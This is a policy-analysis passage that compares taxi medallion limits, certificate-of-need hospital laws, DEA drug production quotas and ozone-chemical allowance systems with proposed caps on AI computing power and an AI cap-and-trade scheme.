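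More than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy by 2019. In 2022 New York City agreed on a debt relief programme with the drivers' union and Marblegate, a lender. Drivers in the programme owed $550,000 on average, according to FOX 5 NY's *Struggling NYC taxi drivers to get debt relief*. The lender would cut each loan to at most $200,000, and the city would pay $30,000 of that and guarantee the rest (City of New York, 2022). A driver would repay the remaining $170,000 at about $1,200 a month over 25 years, with interest of about 7%.

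By the end of 2024, lenders had forgiven $473 million in debt for 2,042 owners, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report 2024*. Other lenders refused to take part, and New York Focus' *'I Don't See No Future'* (2024) reported that hundreds of drivers still owed their old debts. Even with the relief, owners had defaulted on 419 medallions by February 2025, according to testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Overview and impact of the Taxi Medallion Owner Relief Program* (2025). The city spent about $66 million on grants and set aside another $50 million for defaults, together about 14% of what it had made from medallions.

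### Why people who gain nothing defend a limit

Gordon Tullock had already explained the waste in lobbying for privileges. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) asked why so many government programmes meant to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else. He answered that the first holders of a privilege take the whole gain when they sell it.

Somebody who bought a medallion for $10 in 1937 and sold it for $5,000 in 1950 received 500 times the purchase price. In the example, a later buyer who pays $600,000 and collects $30,000 a year earns 5%, the same as from any other investment. If the city lifts the limit, this buyer loses both the rent and the $600,000, and still owes any money borrowed for the purchase. The loss falls on owners who never profited from the limit, because the people who did have already sold their medallions and left the industry.

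A politician who abolishes the limit will ruin immigrant drivers, not the rich insiders people usually picture. These drivers obeyed the rules and, in New York, bought their medallions from the city itself. Their complaint is fair, and it makes reform harder. The economist Kay (2004) pointed out in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* that announcing the change well in advance doesn't help much, because nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. Dublin partly solved the problem by giving new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers. Kay thought the damage from permit limits was irreversible. Uber showed that new technology can destroy a permit's value even when no politician dares to, with brutal results for the last buyers.

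The scarcity soon returned, when the city temporarily capped the number of app-based cars in 2018. Evidently a permit can become valuable without being a formal title. Licences for these cars do not carry the same property rights as a medallion, but Daus, who ran the city's taxi commission during its first big auctions, writes in *In Depth with Daus* that the asking price for one rose from around $9,000 in June 2021 to $20,000 six months later and then to about $28,000.

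Medallions are no longer scarce in the old sense, since owners were keeping almost 3,900 of the 13,587 in storage at the end of 2024. Most yellow-cab drivers lease, and their weekly payments have risen 32% since 2022 (Khalifeh, 2026, *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*). Even so, the taxi industry has helped to keep Waymo out of New York City, though its driverless cars give more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten other American cities. In January 2026 the governor proposed legalising commercial robotaxi trials in the state outside the city, but she withdrew the proposal a month later. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, credits labour unions and the mayor as well as the taxi industry.

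They also had plenty of opponents. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York State in the first half of 2026, according to Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, though most of it went to a campaign about insurance.

### How a certificate of need works

In 35 states and Washington, D.C., a company that wants to open a hospital, add beds or buy certain equipment must first convince a state agency that the area needs it. New York began restricting hospital construction in 1964. In 1975 Congress threatened to withhold federal money from states without such a law, and within four years all but three states had one.

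Certificate-of-need laws were originally meant to save money. At the time, insurers and the government paid hospitals whatever their treatment cost, so a hospital could build too many beds, fill them with patients who did not need to be there and charge insurers and the government for their care. In 1983 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began paying a fixed amount per diagnosis, which removed much of that incentive. Congress repealed its 1975 law in 1986, but most states kept theirs. Supporters now mainly argue that the laws protect hospitals that treat poor patients at a loss.

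*What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) describes the procedure in Connecticut. An applicant must publish a newspaper notice at least 20 days before applying. Officials then have 30 days to decide whether the application is complete, and they can ask for more information as often as they like. A complete application gets a 90-day review. If three people ask for a public hearing, the agency must hold one, and it then has up to 60 days after the hearing record closes to decide. In North Carolina, a consultant's help with an application and hearing cost at least $27,000 in 2011, and an appeal could add as much as $300,000.

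Most states let competitors argue against an application, a right that critics call the competitor's veto. Between January 2019 and May 2023, Kentucky refused 57% of the opposed applications that went through formal review and 16% of the unopposed ones. Opposed applications took 10.2 months on average, nearly twice as long as unopposed ones. Competitors probably oppose some kinds of application more than others, so these figures do not show how much difference their objections made. Refusal rates can also understate the effect of opposition. West Virginia refused only 4% of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17% because of opposition.

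No AI proposal discussed here gives companies such a right. The closest is MIRI's draft treaty, under which the United States and China would both have to approve mid-sized training runs. Either government could use this power to hold back the other's companies.

### What the laws did to price, access and quality

Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed the research on certificate-of-need laws with a grant from the Kentucky Hospital Association, which has a stake in the findings. They give more weight to studies that follow states before and after a change in the law, because states with and without these laws differ in many other ways.

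Certificate-of-need laws keep some competitors out. After six states dropped their certificate requirement for outpatient surgery centres, the number of centres per person rose by more than 40%, and by more than 90% in rural areas. States with these laws also tend to have fewer hospital beds, partly because existing hospitals need permission to expand too.

The evidence on prices is much weaker than either side suggests. No study convincingly isolates the effect, and simple comparisons between states give conflicting results. American hospitals negotiate prices with private insurers and accept government rates for many patients, so they can't simply charge more when a competitor stays out of the market. One study of four repeals found that health spending per person fell by 3%. A newer one estimates that repeal cut spending relative to a state's economic output by 7.6%, according to EconoTimes'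 *Study Links Certificate-of-Need Repeals to Lower Health Spending* (2026). Other good studies found no effect on spending or an increase after repeal.

The effect of certificate-of-need laws on quality seems to depend on where the treatment takes place. For operations done only in hospitals, the laws mostly made no difference to quality or lowered it. Several studies found that fewer heart-bypass patients died after repeal, and a comparison across state borders found that heart-attack deaths rose by 6 to 10% three years after a law took effect.

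The evidence for certificate-of-need laws is more favourable outside hospitals. For joint and back surgery, which many surgery centres also perform, most estimates favour the laws, although the studies disagree about particular complications. Hospices scored higher on some measures in states with the laws. Another border study found that patients in regulated states got fewer scans of little medical value and about as many useful ones, as the original planners intended. Officials may be screening out unsafe or unnecessary providers while also protecting hospitals from useful competition.

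It is still unclear whether certificate-of-need laws save rural hospitals. Ohio lost fourteen hospitals with maternity units after its repeal, but nobody knows how many would have closed anyway. The study of outpatient surgery centres found no increase in rural closures, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out that repeal more than doubled them.

Hospitals do not clearly earn more under certificate-of-need laws. Courtemanche and Garuccio calculate average operating margins of 5.1% in states with the laws and 5.9% in states without them. This counts against the claim that insiders always collect a large rent. Medallion owners gained from the limit without needing to expand, but a hospital that wanted to add a wing faced the same officials and the same objections from competitors as a newcomer.

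*Certificate of Need* (Mitchell, 2026), a Cato Institute paper, argues against these laws. It draws on almost 130 studies, according to *New Cato report excoriates certificate of need laws* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). Replying to one of Mitchell's earlier tallies, Courtemanche and Garuccio say the same results could mean that repeal is about as likely to improve matters (51%) as not (49%). That is a fair warning to anyone who expects repeal to transform health care. But the laws make people spend months and large sums on getting permission, so roughly even odds are not enough to justify them.

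### How states got rid of them

Eleven states ended their certificate-of-need programmes by 1990, soon after federal funding stopped depending on them. Full repeal has since become rare, though many states have narrowed their laws. South Carolina repealed most of its law in 2023. In April 2026 Tennessee voted to end the requirement for most acute-care hospitals from 2030. It will instead license hospitals on condition that they treat poor patients, which directly addresses the main modern argument for the old system. Delaware, Iowa and Maine loosened their rules this year.

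Federal money, which Washington used to spread these laws in 1975, is again a large part of the explanation, this time for their removal. The Trump administration gives states a higher score in the competition for $50 billion in rural health funding if they weaken the laws. HFMA's *States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026) counts 17 states that promised changes, while CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws* counts six.

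Hospital associations usually defend certificate-of-need laws, but Tennessee's association stayed neutral because its members disagreed. Sam Hazen, who runs the hospital chain HCA, pushed for repeal. A company that plans to build a lot has less to gain from a freeze, so a fast-growing data-centre owner might likewise oppose a moratorium. In North Carolina, where an eye surgeon has been fighting the law in court since 2020, the hospital lobby wants to keep it, according to *Fixing NC's troubled hospital approval system* (Thomae, 2026).

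### What carries over to AI

| | Taxi medallion | Certificate of need | Ceiling on training runs | Freeze on new data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm it is supposed to prevent | Crowded streets | Wasteful spending | Catastrophe | Strain on the grid, pollution |
| Who starts with an advantage | The first medallion owners | Existing hospitals | Owners of models above the ceiling | Owners of existing sites |
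| How they can sell it | Sell the medallion | Sell the hospital | Sell the model or the company | Sell the site |
| Whether customers can go elsewhere | Not for a street hail | Across a state border | Yes, unless it is worldwide | Yes, unless it is worldwide |

A freeze on new data centres is the closest match to the medallion, because later buyers of existing sites would pay full price for permits that the first owners got for free. After ten years, pension funds that had never earned more than a normal return from the freeze might be asking a government to keep it.

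A ceiling on the FLOP in a training run creates no permits that holders could sell, which removes the simplest form of the trap. But an owner of one of the last large models could still sell shares. The share price would include the profit that investors expected from the ban on competing models, so anyone who bought shares after the ban would lose money if governments lifted it. The percentage cap in California's SB 27 carries less of this risk because it does not restrict newcomers.

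A government that wanted to limit computing power could avoid much of the trap by auctioning permits that last one year. In the taxi example, a buyer would pay at most $30,000 for a one-year permit, and that is the most they could lose on it if the limit ended. Companies would still lose some of the value of their data centres, but AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so that loss would be limited too. Free, permanent permits create the trap, but they are easier to get through a legislature because existing firms support them.

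We cannot judge from either case whether an AI limit would do more good than harm. Too many taxis cause traffic jams, and a city that lifts its limit by mistake can impose it again. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a government that lifted an AI limit by mistake could not correct the error. Supporters of a strict ceiling might welcome a group of investors with a reason to defend it against impatient politicians, but those investors would defend it just as hard after researchers had solved the safety problem.

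The rent a limit creates also depends on how easily customers can go outside its borders. A passenger in Manhattan can't hail a cab in Toronto, so New York's limit could produce a large rent for decades. Hospitals are less protected because patients can cross state lines. Along state borders where only one side required certificates for MRI scanners, counties on the unregulated side had 6.4 more scanners per million people. Computing work crosses borders more easily than patients do, so a limit in one state or country would push a lot of it elsewhere, and owners inside the limit would earn less from the scarcity. A worldwide treaty would prevent that, which would make the limit more effective and the protected models and data centres far more valuable.

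## Production quotas for controlled drugs and ozone-depleting chemicals

New York limited taxis mainly to clear its streets. Two other American quota systems resemble a compute cap more closely, because governments set the quantity to prevent serious harm to other people. One limits addictive medicines, and after more than fifty years it still contributes to shortages. The other limited the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and it had almost nothing left to ration after six and a half years.

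### How the United States rations amphetamine

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a law-enforcement agency, caps yearly American production of every drug in Schedules I and II of the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II is for medicines that people often abuse, including morphine, oxycodone and amphetamine, the active ingredient in the attention-deficit medicine Adderall. The law requires DEA to allow enough for medicine, research, industry, exports and reserve stocks. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) set this year's initial caps, including 150 grams for heroin and 26.45 million grams for one form of amphetamine.

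DEA then divides each total among factories. A factory that makes the active ingredient needs a manufacturing quota, and a factory that turns it into pills needs a procurement quota to buy it. According to Brookings (2026), this took about 4,000 decisions a year even before DEA began splitting each factory's quota by purpose in 2023. Companies apply the previous spring, reporting their sales, stocks and plans, and those with a record of high output tend to get more. They pay nothing for the quota, cannot sell it to each other, and lose whatever they have not used by 31 December.

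Factories usually receive only part of their yearly quota in January and have to apply again for the rest. In 2024 the DEA tried releasing procurement quotas every three months, but gave up within months after delays threatened the supply of morphine. It now releases most of them in two instalments, except for injectable drugs.

### The shortage that began in 2022

Adderall ran short in the autumn of 2022. In a joint letter the following August, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the DEA blamed a production delay at one manufacturer and record demand (FDA and DEA, 2023). Pharmacies had dispensed 45.5% more stimulants in 2021 than in 2012. But the agencies reported that amphetamine makers had sold only about 70% of their 2022 quota and could have made about a billion more doses.

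Brookings argues that the quota system itself can leave quota unused, so the unused quota may not clear the system of blame. A batch of active ingredient takes three or four months to make, and turning it into pills takes several more weeks or months, so quota granted in the autumn may expire before the factory can use it. A company whose factory has broken down also has a reason to keep quota it can't use, because next year's share depends partly on this year's output. DEA believes it has no power to take quota from a company that is obeying the rules, so in 2023 it could only ask companies to give up what they did not intend to use.

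Both accounts are probably partly right. The 70% figure shows that the national quota total did not hold back production in 2022. It doesn't show whether the unused quota was allotted to the right manufacturers or arrived in time. An outsider would need each company's allotments and their dates to find out, and DEA treats the data behind them as confidential.

The shortage then spread to methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin and Concerta) and lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse), because doctors moved patients to those drugs and DEA had not allowed for the extra patients when it set the quotas. After Vyvanse lost its exclusive rights in August 2023, its sales fell only modestly, whereas sales of a popular brand normally fall by 75 to 85% within six months of generic competition. Brookings infers that DEA had given the quota to the brand and not to its new competitors. If so, the quota protected an incumbent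 because of its past output, much as a compute quota based on the size of a company's existing data centres would.

Relying on past sales also makes it hard to correct a total that was set too low. Suppose patients need 100 units, the quota is 90, and late allotments hold sales to 80. A regulator that sets the next quota 10% above last year's sales will allow only 88 when patients still need 100. DEA answers that it also uses FDA forecasts, companies' reports and current prescription data. That should help, but a patient who gives up looking for a pharmacy with Adderall in stock may not appear in the sales figures.

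DEA can raise a total during the year but seldom does. Of the 383 totals it set from 2021 through 2025, it changed only 20, and it lowered six of those. Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time* reports that in October 2025, three years into the shortage, DEA raised the limit for Adderall's main ingredient from 21.2 to 26.5 million grams. DEA still denied that medical demand exceeded the quota, and said companies needed the increase to develop new products.

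Methylphenidate and lisdexamfetamine were still on the shortage list in July 2026. On 10 November, DEA (2026) adjusted the total 2026 quotas for amphetamine, methylphenidate and the painkiller hydromorphone. PolicyRisk's *DEA Boosts Amphetamine Quotas* describes the changes as increases. The changes came 51 days before the quotas expire, less time than it takes to make one batch of active ingredient. On 25 November, DEA proposed further adjustments for 2026.

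DEA could set quotas too low even without corrupt officials or a cartel of drug companies. Before and during the opioid epidemic, it approved large increases in painkiller production, and Congress later blamed it for them. In 2018 Congress ordered it to subtract estimated misuse from the quotas for five opioids. An agency with that history has good reason to fear allowing too much production more than allowing too little. AI regulators would probably have the same bias, because people would blame them for a catastrophe but would not know which medicines researchers had failed to discover for lack of chips.

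Wosinska argues in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* that responsibility for the quotas should move from the DEA to the FDA. Canada and Britain already leave medical use of these drugs mainly to their health authorities, and rely more on supervising prescriptions than on tight national limits. Health economists at Brookings credit similar measures, along with prosecutions, for most of the American progress against prescription opioid abuse. Quotas did little to prevent the opioid epidemic and now make it harder for people to fill ordinary prescriptions.

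### Xanax or Adderall?

Scott Alexander defends Plan A's chip rules by comparing them to the rules for controlled medicines. To show how little such rules cost, he cites Xanax, an anxiety drug that sells for $14 a month. But Xanax is in Schedule IV, as he notes, and the DEA sets no production quotas for that schedule. Its makers have to register, keep records and accept inspections, but they can make as much as they can sell. The price of Xanax is therefore good evidence about the cost of paperwork but no evidence about the cost of a production cap.

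Adderall, which Alexander mentions alongside Xanax, is subject to both the paperwork and a production cap. Astral Codex Ten concedes that patients and doctors "suffer occasional crippling shortages". "Occasional" understates a disruption that began in 2022 and had regulators still adjusting quotas four years later.

Xanax is a fair comparison for the registration and inspection rules that Alexander lists in that essay. But the full plan also caps each country's computing power, which makes it more like Adderall. Its separate caps on private and monitored computing could cause the same trouble as the DEA's subdivided quotas, because a company that had reached one cap could not use spare room under another.

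Chips would be easier to ration than pills in one respect, because they work for several years. A late permit would slow a company's growth but leave it with the computing power it already had, whereas a patient runs out of Adderall in a month. The government could also let companies resell permits. A drug company with a broken factory gains nothing by giving up its quota, but it would have a financial reason to do so if it could sell the quota to a competitor.

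### How the ozone limits worked

The makers of ozone-depleting chemicals could sell their quotas. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, expanded foam and cleaned circuit boards. They also drifted into the upper atmosphere, where their chlorine destroyed the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would freeze CFC use at its 1986 level and halve it by 1998. Those countries went further and ended nearly all their CFC production by the start of 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

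The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave free allowances to the country's five CFC makers and to importers, in proportion to their 1986 business. Controlling these few companies was much easier than supervising the thousands that used CFCs. Companies could trade allowances, and the EPA weighted each chemical by the damage it did to the ozone layer. CFC-113 does about 80% as much damage per kilogram as CFC-11, so a company could give up the right to make 80 kilograms of CFC-11 and make 100 kilograms of CFC-113 instead.

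This was grandfathering, as with the first taxi medallions, and EPA expected it to bring the makers billions of dollars. In 1989 Congress decided to tax away much of the windfall. From January 1990 companies paid a tax of $1.37 a pound on the most common CFCs, which had previously sold for less than a dollar, and by 1995 the tax had risen to $5.35.

Suppose a pound of CFC costs 70 cents to make and the cap alone would raise its price to $2.50. The scarcity rent is $1.80. A tax of $1.37 leaves the maker 43 cents of that rent, and buyers still pay $2.50. Now suppose the cap alone would have raised the price only to $1.50. The tax then raises the price to $2.07, buyers want less than the cap permits, and the allowances are worth nothing. The economist Robert Stavins thinks that, as in this second case, the tax rather than the cap may have limited American use. A government unsure how much scarcity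 its cap will create can therefore use a tax to keep producers from collecting a large windfall, but it risks cutting production more than it planned.

High prices also attracted smugglers. Millions of cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and factories in developing countries could legally make it. By the mid-1990s, customs officers in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value. The trade shrank as drivers replaced their old cars. Demand for smuggled advanced AI chips may not shrink in this way, because AI developers keep wanting more.

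The limits still worked. Countries have ended about 99% of their production and use of the controlled chemicals, according to a 2022 assessment backed by the United Nations. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Why the CFC cap could end

The cap was set to fall to zero for ordinary uses, after which nobody held a valuable allowance or had a reason to lobby for keeping the system. Buyers didn't resist much either, because they had found substitutes. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make boards that needed no cleaning. DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, had long resisted regulation, but it expected to sell the replacement chemicals. In 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, it promised to stop making CFCs. As with Yandle's bootleggers, DuPont's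 commercial interest did not make the policy wrong.

The Montreal Protocol had some central control. It barred members from trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to convert their factories. But it did not need a body like MIRI's council, in which the United States or China could block any change. Members can tighten the schedule by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries.

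Some exemptions to the phase-outs lasted for years. American strawberry growers could still use methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, in shrinking amounts for more than a decade after its 2005 phase-out date. Asthma inhalers could contain CFCs until the end of 2008. Their replacements had new patents and no cheap generic versions, and the economist and physician Anupam Jena and colleagues found that the average amount insured patients paid for an inhaler rose from about $14 to $25. Inhalers had used very little CFC, so the change cost patients a lot for a small benefit to the ozone layer. The money went to the patent owners, who were not subject to the CFC tax.

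### The same system for refrigerants

Many substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. EPA tried to restrict them under its ozone powers, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that it could not use those powers to make companies replace HFCs. Congress passed a separate law in 2020. Although EPA needed this new legislation, critics of compute caps could call the episode an example of enforcement spreading.

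The new law cuts American production and use of HFCs in steps:

| From | Limit, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 90% |
| 2024 | 60% |
| 2029 | 30% |
| 2034 | 20% |
| 2036 | 15% |

EPA again gives allowances away for free, mostly to companies that made or imported HFCs in the past. Each allowance lasts one year. A company that sells some must give up another 5% of the amount sold, so every trade slightly lowers the total. Certain uses get priority, including inhalers, military equipment and the etching of computer chips.

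This system is more likely than the CFC one to last. The limit stops falling at 15%, so regulators will still be handing out allowances in 2037. Congress also did not add a tax like the one on CFCs, so allowance holders keep the scarcity rent. Companies have gone to court over which past years should count towards their share, the kind of contest Krueger described in India.

To enforce the cap, EPA wanted to track every cylinder of refrigerant with a QR code and ban disposable cylinders, but in 2023 an appeals court struck down both rules because Congress had not authorised them. Anthropic had no comparable protection when BIS took Fable offline.

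### Which conditions hold for AI chips

| | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | Five in the United States | Even fewer for the most advanced chips |
| Substitutes | Other chemicals did most of the same jobs without destroying much ozone | Better algorithms need fewer chips but can produce the same dangerous abilities |
| End point | Almost zero, on a published date | None in MIRI's draft or Plan A |
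| Scarcity rent | Congress taxed much of it | Depends on the law |
| Signs of cheating | Chemicals in the air | Large data centres are visible, but algorithms are not |

A government could copy the CFC tax fairly easily, and a cap on compute would be easier to enforce because there are few chipmakers. The difference in how substitutes affect the cap is much harder to overcome. The CFC cap got easier to maintain as substitutes improved, because a refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food cold without damaging the ozone layer. Better algorithms make a compute cap harder to maintain, which is why MIRI also wants to restrict research. The Montreal Protocol never had to restrict research, and governments wanted chemists to discover as much as possible.

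Cheating on limits on AI computing is also harder to detect than cheating on limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2018 scientists found from air measurements, without needing company records, that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for years, though countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. Inspectors can spot a large data centre in satellite images, but they have to look inside to learn what its chips are doing.

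CFC makers knew when their production quotas would end. Under a compute cap with no end date, permits would keep their value until somebody decided that more advanced AI was safe to build, and permit owners would have a say in that debate.

### A cap-and-trade system for AI

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) is the most explicit attempt to apply tradable allowances to AI. Bornstein and Bedi mainly want to reduce AI's pollution and help small companies and academics compete with the largest companies, rather than prevent a catastrophe. Their system would cover only inference, the computation that a finished model does for customers, because they think limiting training would do too much harm to research.

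Companies that use more than a certain amount of computation, which Bornstein and Bedi do not specify, would get free allowances each year. They could sell spare ones or save them. The formula is:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP the company uses. The benchmark is the electricity an efficient company would need per FLOP. Carbon markets have set similar benchmarks at 90% of average emissions per unit of output, or at the level of the best tenth of producers. The government could raise the assistance factor to reward clean energy or stop a company from moving abroad, and lower it to punish dirty energy, past violations or monopolistic behaviour.

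Suppose the benchmark is 1 unit of electricity per unit of computation and the assistance factor is 1. A company that does 100 units of computation with 80 units of electricity gets 100 allowances and can sell 20. A less efficient company that uses 110 units of electricity for the same computation must buy 10. If the first company doubles its computation, it gets 200 allowances, needs 160 and can sell 40.

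Bornstein and Bedi's system doesn't cap the total, because allowances grow with output, and an efficient company earns more from them by computing more. They chose this design so that companies would not have to turn customers away or relocate, but it lacks the main advantage of the CFC limits, a total that governments fixed in advance and lowered on schedule.

They do offer a proof that companies would compute less if computation required allowances. In their model, a company weighs the better results it gets from more computation, x, against the cost of each FLOP, a. It does best by choosing x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), where k describes how quickly results improve. If each FLOP also uses up an allowance worth b, the cost becomes a + b and the best choice of x is smaller. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, for example, the company chooses 10 units of computation, and adding an allowance price of 0.01 reduces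 that to about 7.1.

But the proof assumes that a company's allowance stays the same however much it computes. Under the proposed formula, a company exactly at the benchmark would get one more allowance for each one it used, so the extra cost would disappear and it would go back to 10. A delay in updating the allowance would weaken this effect without removing it. The proof therefore supports a fixed allowance or a simple tax better than it supports the proposed system.

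Measuring an AI company's output in FLOP is also a mistake, because FLOP are an input and customers want answers. A carbon market can count a steel company's output in tonnes of steel, which is what its customers want. Under a FLOP measure, a company that found a way to give the same answers with half the computation would lose half its allowance. Bornstein and Bedi praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek for this kind of improvement. Counting answers would be better, although companies might then split one long answer into several short ones.

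Small companies probably would not profit much. Those below the size threshold, along with most academics, would have no allowances to sell. To profit, larger start-ups would have to be more efficient than companies that design their own chips and data centres. Google might be one of the main sellers, since it has already cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, according to figures Bornstein and Bedi cite. The assistance factor would also give officials the kind of discretion that companies lobby over. A weight for "monopolistic actions" would depend on who was in office, unlike the weights in the CFC market, which were based on chemistry.

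The best parts of the proposal let companies trade and save allowances, which would fix two of the worst faults in the drug quotas. A company with unused allowances would have a reason to sell them, and allowances issued late would not expire on 31 December. A better version would set a falling total, auction the allowances and let companies keep unused ones. If pollution is the concern, a charge on emissions from power stations would be simpler, since it would not penalise data centres that use clean electricity.

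For anyone worried about dangerous AI, a limit on inference alone could be worse than no limit. It would make serving customers more expensive without limiting training, so a company might move chips from customers to research. SB 27 is meant to move chips the other way.
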